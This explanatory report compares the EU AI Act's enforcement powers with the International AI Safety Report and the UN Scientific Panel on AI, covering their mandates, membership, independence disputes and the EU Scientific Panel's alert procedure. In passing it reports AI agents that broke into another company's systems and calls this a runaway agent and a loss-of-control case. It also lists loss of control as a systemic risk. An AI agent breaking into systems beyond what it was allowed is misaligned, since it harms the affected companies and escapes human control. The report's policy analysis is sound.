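# Regional AI Regulation and International Scientific Assessments of AI Risk

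## What a binding regulation does and what a scientific assessment does

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can fine a company that offers a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts, can publish a report. Both bodies deal with many of the same dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that humans cannot control. Companies are legally required to comply with the Commission, but they risk at most their reputation if they disregard the UN Panel.

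The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) is the main example of a regional regulation on AI, meaning rules that a group of neighbouring states agree on and that apply across all of them. In EU law, "regulation" also means a law that binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Under the Act, the Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The 3% is the larger figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the fixed sum hardly matters to the big developers. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, notes that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules.

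A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing evidence that appointed experts write to inform governments. It has no legal force. The longest-running one on AI is the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), which grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as synthesising scientific evidence to support informed policymaking and states that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

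The UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, works under a similar restriction. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and stay out of military matters. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". It presents its findings to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that also has no power to regulate.

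The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's legal definitions of a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) and an AI system. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. An AI system needs further parts besides a model, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system, and the model inside it is a GPAI model.

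The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the company charges for it and wherever the company is based, so a Californian firm that gives its model away to European customers is a provider.

### Finding, judging and ordering

People who argue about AI governance often fail to distinguish between finding that a risk exists, judging whether it is acceptable, and ordering someone to reduce it.

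Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Researchers can, at least in principle, estimate both. But even if they did so perfectly, and everyone agreed that a certain model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital network from 1% to 2%, the estimates would not determine whether 2% is too much. That depends on what the model is good for, who would bear the harm, what it would cost to prevent and how cautious people want to be. Scientists have no special authority on most of these questions. And anyone who concludes that 2% is too much still needs legal power to make the developer act.

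Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was a weak finding, because the tests had not shown that the models would provide such help. The companies themselves decided that release was acceptable if they added safeguards. The European Commission could not have ordered those safeguards at the time, because its enforcement powers over model providers began only on 2 August 2026.

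Many bodies investigate AI, with very different access to the evidence. The UN Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the Report does the same, so both depend on what companies, universities and government testers choose to publish or share. The Commission can demand more. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for information and documents, and access to models for evaluation, among the Commission's new powers. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or refuses access to its model. The other two grounds for a fine are breaking the Act's rules and failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested.

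The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, are the EU's legislators and make most of the judgements about how much risk is acceptable. They made many of them when they wrote the Act, which bans some uses of AI and allows others under conditions. The Commission can later adjust some of these decisions, including the list of high-risk uses. Within these limits, the provider of a very capable model first judges whether that model's risks are acceptable, and the Commission may disagree. Neither the Report nor the UN Panel has a mandate to say how much risk is too much.

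Only public authorities can issue binding orders. For general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, that authority is the European Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission sets. The Commission's first formal step under its new powers was a mild one, requesting information from model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026.

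The mandates separate these acts more clearly than the documents do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives mild policy advice in its first publication. It writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding legislation with softer instruments such as voluntary commitments and technical standards, and it calls a UN-based forum for dialogue between developers, states and scientists a promising option. In the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, the Panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, went further. Speaking for herself and not for the Panel, she called the risks "too high", which is a judgment about whether they are acceptable.

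Unlike a regulation, a scientific assessment is non-prescriptive and not legally binding, but choosing what it covers still involves a value judgement. The 2026 Report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition addressed.

### The AI Act in outline

For AI systems, the Act's rules depend mainly on what people use a system for. The strictest rules ban some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7%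 of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than double the maximum fine for providers of GPAI models.

The category below banned uses is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Providers of these systems will have to run a risk-management process, keep logs, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. In July 2026 the legislators passed amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed these rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products that other EU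 laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

A third group of systems has only transparency obligations. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act places no obligations on any other systems. When it first proposed the Act, the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

Sorting by use works badly for a model that has no single use. The same model may draft emails in one product and rank job applicants in another, and its developer may never learn about either. The Act therefore puts separate duties on the providers of GPAI models, whatever others later build with them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets these out. Every GPAI provider must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on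 the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers of the most capable models have further duties under the AI Act because legislators regard these models as carrying systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological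 and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under the computing threshold, a legal duty can arise before anyone has found anything wrong. A provider takes on the extra obligations because its model required a large amount of computation, which is a rough proxy for what the model can do. The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the group subject to these obligations, but it has to make that case itself.

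Enforcement follows the same split between models and systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, has sole authority over GPAI models, while national authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most AI systems. The AI Office also handles systems when one company provides both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

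Much of this national enforcement system was late. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026, as Marcelin notes, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The Act also provides for the EU Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and the national authorities. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with the UN Panel.

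### Two histories side by side

The law and the assessments developed over the same few years. The Commission proposed the AI Act more than two years before the Bletchley summit, and the UK government (2024) published an interim edition of the Report in spring 2024, while the EU was completing the Act. The table includes the Code of Practice, which GPAI providers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act.

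| Date | Binding law in the EU | International scientific assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| November 2023 | | Governments at the Bletchley summit agree to the work that becomes the Report |
| Spring 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act | Interim Report (17 May) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force (1 August) | |
| January 2025 | | First full Report |
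| July and August 2025 | Code of Practice appears (10 July); duties for GPAI providers begin (2 August) | UN General Assembly creates the UN Panel (26 August) |
| February 2026 | | Second Report; General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members |
| July 2026 | Amendments to the Act enter into force (27 July) | UN Panel publishes its preliminary report (1 July) |
| August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin (2 August); by then the EU Scientific Panel has held its first meeting | |

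The UN Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027 according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The AI Act has no such renewal date and stays in force until EU legislators change it.

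## How the international assessments of AI are produced

A scientific assessment cannot compel anyone, so it has influence only if readers find its authors credible. It therefore matters who chose them, who paid for the work and who could change the text. The Report and the UN Panel handle these questions differently, although some of the same scientists work on both.

### The International AI Safety Report

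The governments that met at Bletchley wanted a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned the Report to provide one. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, houses part of the secretariat, which provides operational support. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, supplies the rest.

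*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes an April 2025 notice in which the British government said it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason the government gave was Mila's relationship with Bengio, the Report's chair. This made practical sense because the Report needed researchers and writers who answered to the chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as British procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish that assessment, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that officials had made one.

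The chair had authority over the Report's scope and the choice of writers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides Bengio, nearly all at universities, research institutes and think tanks in Europe and North America. None has a listed post at a company that builds leading models. The chair and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility for it.

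Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the UN each nominated one person. The 29 include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Many of the writers, however, work at American universities. The nominees give technical feedback but have no veto.

Outside specialists first review early drafts of the parts they know about. The team then sends a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company can therefore comment on a passage about its own models, but the writers decide whether to change it.

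Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published a first "Key Update" to the January 2025 edition before the next one was due because a yearly edition was too slow. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a second update on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. No further update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition. Kahl also notes that Bengio's last documented term as chair ran to 31 March 2026 and could find no renewal, so it is unclear who would lead a third edition.

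### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in resolution A/RES/79/325. An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of the applicants. He had to weigh expertise against a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, consider nominations from member states, and include no more than two people of any nationality. The Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, this time without consensus, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. Guterres called it a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" (Euronews, 2026).

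Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March 2026.

Four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies two members with such jobs, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Members of the Panel write its assessments, whereas company staff review drafts of the Report but do not write them.

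The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks its donors in its first report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from other UN bodies. Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the text. They report to the Panel on content and to the university only on administration, which is meant to prevent UN officials from influencing the findings. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings before publication.

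Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money. They preferred to draw on a working group of all the agencies that deal with AI. The secretariat now includes staff from several agencies, but the office coordinates it.

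The members wrote their first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They describe the text as a "broad consensus", which does not require any member to endorse every point. It is much wider in scope than the Report, and its seven domains include agriculture, health, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as security and the technology itself.

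Military AI is the main omission. The members interpret their non-military mandate as excluding autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. Governments therefore receive an assessment of how a lone criminal might use AI and a pathogen, but not of how an army might use them.

Between annual reports, the Panel can publish thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. In July 2026 it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely topics. The first brief, published on 21 September, instead dealt with AI agents that had broken into another company's systems that summer. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders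 would have it at their yearly gathering in New York.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments take part in almost every stage of its work. They help choose the questions and review drafts, and a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, but governments must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

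| | The Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the questions | The chair and writing team, after consultation | The members, within a non-military mandate | Governments and scientists |
| Role of governments in review | Nominees comment on a draft | None | Review drafts |
| Who approves the text | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line for the summary |
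| Time between full assessments | About a year | One year | Six to seven years |

A six-year cycle would be too slow to be of much use for AI. A study cited by the UN Panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, task length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase. Most of the early chapters would describe products no longer in use. The UN Panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, and its first brief within weeks of the events it covers.

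The Panel gave up some scrutiny to work this quickly. Its account of how it prepared the July report mentions meetings of the members but no outside reviewers, and presents the text as a foundation for consulting external experts afterwards. The reference list shows signs of haste, with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* entered twice and the same OECD volume on schools three times. These errors do no harm in themselves, but a slower process tends to catch them. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The International AI Safety Report, with two stages of outside review and about a year between editions, falls somewhere between the UN Panel and the IPCC in speed and scrutiny.

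Unlike IPCC summaries, neither AI assessment has text that governments have accepted. A minister who disputes a sentence in an IPCC summary is disputing something their own country's delegation accepted. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the UN Panel's report does not represent any government's views. American officials have the least reason to feel bound by the assessments, since their government nominated nobody to the Report's advisory panel and voted against appointing the UN Panel.

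The UN had reasons not to copy the IPCC. Government approval takes time and reduces independence. Tucker and colleagues call the summary, which governments approve line by line, the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC also works by consensus. Under the same rule, the UN Panel's July report would have needed the assent of a government that had voted against appointing its authors five months earlier. The report probably would not have appeared in time for the Global Dialogue, and might not have appeared at all.

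The Panel's degree of independence from governments was a political outcome. In Oweke's account, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate design, in which a committee of experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could then review it, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The General Assembly created a single body of experts, and its resolution left open how that body would set its procedures. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and administer the rules, whereas the IPCC's member states do this themselves.

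### The same people on both bodies

Bengio is one of several links between the two assessments. The Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir and the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Report and members of the UN Panel. Mila, which shares the Report's secretariat, lists among its achievements that several people from its community contributed to the UN report. Bengio also sits on the EU Scientific Panel.

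The overlap in membership is reasonable because few people understand frontier AI well, have the standing to chair such a body, and don't work for the companies concerned. Forty strangers could hardly have written a report in three months if none of them had done similar work before. The overlap also makes it easier to divide the subject between the bodies. Bengio's 2026 Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN Panel.

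The UN Panel cites the Report for several important claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that current governance instruments are insufficient. A policymaker who finds the two assessments in agreement may therefore mistake them for two independent opinions. If the Report had been wrong on one of these points, the UN Panel might well have repeated the mistake, and readers would have taken the repetition as confirmation.

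Tucker and colleagues raise a related worry, that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. The July report supports this only in part, since several of its eight main findings concern access, language, human rights and the conditions under which AI is useful to poorer countries. It discusses, for example, machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel's choice of a runaway AI agent as the subject of its first brief, ahead of the environment and child safety, is stronger evidence for the worry, though ignoring the year's most discussed incident would have been odd. Tucker and colleagues make a better-supported point when they ask for a published method. The Panel writes that it focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks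 but does not explain how it ranked them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the members' research agendas.

Bengio's advocacy is another source of strain. On 13 October 2026 he joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The letter proposes a specific policy, and Bengio, one of its best-known signatories, co-chairs a panel that may not prescribe policy. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and keep their right to speak, but a government that dislikes the Panel's findings could use the letter against it.

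The available evidence doesn't suggest that Bengio uses the Panel to spread alarm. At the launch of the September brief, a reporter asked about recent claims that AI could kill everyone within a few years. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Listeners may disagree about whether that remark reflects a scientist's caution or an employer's interest, which is the problem with having company staff on the Panel.

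Kahl criticises the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything. Each body checks its own appointment and may assume that someone else has considered how the appointments interact. For example, the British government appointed Bengio to the advisory board of a research-funding programme, the Alignment Project, which later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The board has no role in choosing grants, and the government announced the award publicly. But when asked in the House of Lords what interests the board's members had declared, the government did not address the question. Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the work it is handing over. Kahl thinks the UN Panel did this well because officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such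 as recusal where necessary.

### Objections and replies

The UN Panel's critics think this vetting is worth less because the public can't see it. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found that the July report includes no individual members' declarations and names donors without giving amounts or conditions. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish individual declarations and set up a similar committee. They stress that the missing information is not evidence of capture.

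The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, four days after the first brief, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief, which was about OpenAI's agents, was hardly flattering to the company. Still, itemised disclosure in July would have let readers judge the ties before a newspaper reported them.

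The Secretary-General drew up the UN's list of experts, regional balance shaped it, and governments voted on it, so some critics think the selection was political from the start. Governments influenced only the choice of people, once for three years, and have no vote on what those people write. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments have power over the wording. The Report also involved a political choice, since one government appointed its chair. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* defends the UN's route because it gives every country a shared scientific basis, and contrasts it with a G7 meeting at which a few heads of state sat with technology executives. For a country without its own experts, that shared basis may matter more than the list's imperfections.

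The phrase "broad consensus" has also drawn criticism. The UN Panel's mandate is to document disagreement among scientists, and Tucker and colleagues complain that its report plays down disagreement. The members do acknowledge considerable uncertainty, listing seven areas where they can't yet draw confident conclusions. They also cite both a study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. But these are gaps and conflicts in the literature. The report doesn't identify which points divided the 40 members or how many dissented. Adding a few signed dissenting notes would take little extra time.

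Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI. The definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio traces a drift in this direction through official definitions since 2019 and fears that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel names design and deployment decisions elsewhere in the report as the primary drivers of harm. The Panel also writes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The flaw is therefore in the definition rather than the analysis, but officials copy definitions more often. EU legislators dealt with the problem by defining the provider separately and assigning the duties to it.

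The Panel documents the concentration of power in AI at length. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a UN-backed Global AI Fund, which it treats as the Panel's remedy, would not solve the problem, because a country could build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This economic argument seems right. The Panel's support for the fund is weaker than the article implies, since the members wrote only that such financing "may help" and noted that the Secretary-General had proposed it. Still, it is awkward that a body which may not prescribe policy spoke favourably of a proposal by the official who nominated its members.

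Description and recommendation are also hard to separate in the Report. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the 2026 edition as recommending several layers of risk management, although Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations. Both descriptions are defensible, because a finding that several safeguards together work better than one is scientific but will sound like advice to a minister.

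Tucker and colleagues also ask why the UN Panel dwelt on the inadequacy of governance frameworks instead of building on laws already in operation, such as the EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that governments that think existing law is useless will turn to improvised measures. Their example is a June 2026 US export-control directive that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The Panel would presumably answer that, as its report states, there is little evidence on how well such instruments work. That was certainly true of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in July 2026, before enforcement had begun.

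## The EU bodies that advise on and enforce the AI Act

Three bodies advise the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on GPAI models for the European Commission. The AI Board represents the member states, the Advisory Forum brings in companies, academics and civil society, and the EU Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts. Of the three, only the panel has a formal procedure for warning the AI Office about a particular model. This procedure is the Act's most direct way for a scientific judgement to lead to a legal order, though an order never follows automatically.

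### Who does what

The AI Office can open an investigation without waiting for any adviser. It has launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. According to the legal news site Mondaq, those businesses have a statutory right to complain about a model provider, and a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. These businesses are a useful source because they work with the models every day, but they depend on the company they would be complaining about.

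National governments can follow enforcement through the AI Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the EU Scientific Panel works, requires the AI Office to inform the Board before acting on a warning from the panel. The Office must also report to the Board regularly on the panel's requests for company documents, and consult it before evaluating a model. A government that wants to shield its national AI company can argue its case at the Board but cannot veto an investigation.

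The Advisory Forum is much larger and more general, with 174 members whom the Commission picked from more than 700 applicants (La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell'Unione Europea*). The EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent places, as do standardisation bodies (the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). In November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, one from a Portuguese data analytics company to represent commercial views and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights organisation, to represent non-commercial views. The AI Office then asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents (the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026)). Companies can openly argue for their interests in the Forum, but their employees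 cannot join the EU Scientific Panel.

National authorities, which enforce the rules for most AI systems, can get help from the panel's experts in their own investigations. This help matters most for small countries, whose authorities are unlikely to employ anyone who has tested a frontier model. An authority sends a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate. The office must also consider how much time the experts have and whether all member states are getting fair access to them. If it agrees to the request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors.

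### The EU Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and the implementing regulation limits it to 60 members. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These three countries belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to them. The Commission can leave a country out if none of its applicants meet the criteria, or if filling the place would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 on a full panel.

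The European Commission's published membership list has 49 people from those countries and 11 from elsewhere, including two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel, seven have the maximum of three, and Liechtenstein has none. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

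No member may be an employee of a provider of AI systems or GPAI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This is stricter than the rule for the UN Panel, which includes staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission must publish these declarations and members' CVs, which is much of what the UN Panel's critics want the UN to do. The rule on contracts requires judgement, for example about whether a small research grant from a provider could affect a member's independence.

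Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The last exception is broad and could cover an opinion that is embarrassing in a trade dispute.

The panel's ordinary work is to advise on which models belong in the most tightly regulated group, help develop tests and templates, and alert the AI Office to risks. For each task the Commission, after consulting the chair, can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requested. Members may also start work on their own initiative. If at least three want a public hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.

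### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal, reasoned warning about a GPAI model that the EU Scientific Panel sends to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, for example because members learn that it gives working instructions for attacking hospital software. The panel may also send one when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines the models that carry systemic risk under the Act.

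Unlike the hospital case, an alert under Article 51 doesn't require a specific danger. It concerns a model's classification, so it can be issued before the model has harmed anybody. A developer might not have declared that a model's training passed the Act's computing threshold, or a model trained with less computation might be as capable as those above the threshold. The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users among the factors the Commission considers.

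Under the regulation, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's whole membership, so a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes however many people attend. Absence and abstention therefore have the same effect as voting against. The panel may be able to avoid this by using a "silence procedure", which the regulation requires its voting rules to cover. Under that procedure, a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline, so members who never answered would help an alert to pass.

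The written alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information its members gathered themselves. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The two weeks start only when the Office considers the alert complete, so it could gain time by asking for more information. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though it does require reasons when the Office refuses the panel's request for company documents.

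Before the panel decides on an alert, a rapporteur may ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a provider, if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the provider's trade secrets, and may refuse it.

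Even when it agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents. If the panel later voted on an alert that relied on them, at least 28 of the 31 members in favour would not have read that evidence. The restriction protects companies from leaks, which would make them less willing to cooperate. But it also makes a majority harder to reach when the best evidence is confidential.

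### From an information request to a fine

The Commission has four main powers over model providers, and the panel has a part in the first three.

| Step | Condition | The EU Scientific Panel's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance, or the panel needs it for its tasks | 20 members can seek one |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Documents are not enough to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense | An alert can prompt one, and members can carry it out |
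| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | After an alert, three members advise |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | No formal part |

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. Before sending one, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to give it a chance to cooperate. A provider can have its lawyers reply, but remains responsible for what they write.

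The European Commission's *Article 92* covers evaluations, which are tests of the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts as evaluators, including members of the panel. One person could therefore help write an alert, test the model and then advise on what to do about it. The implementing regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring the Commission, when it appoints a panel member as an evaluator, to check whether the appointment could compromise the member's current work on the panel and, if so, to reassign that work. The Commission adopted separate rules on how providers must give access to their models and how it selects experts. These took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers.

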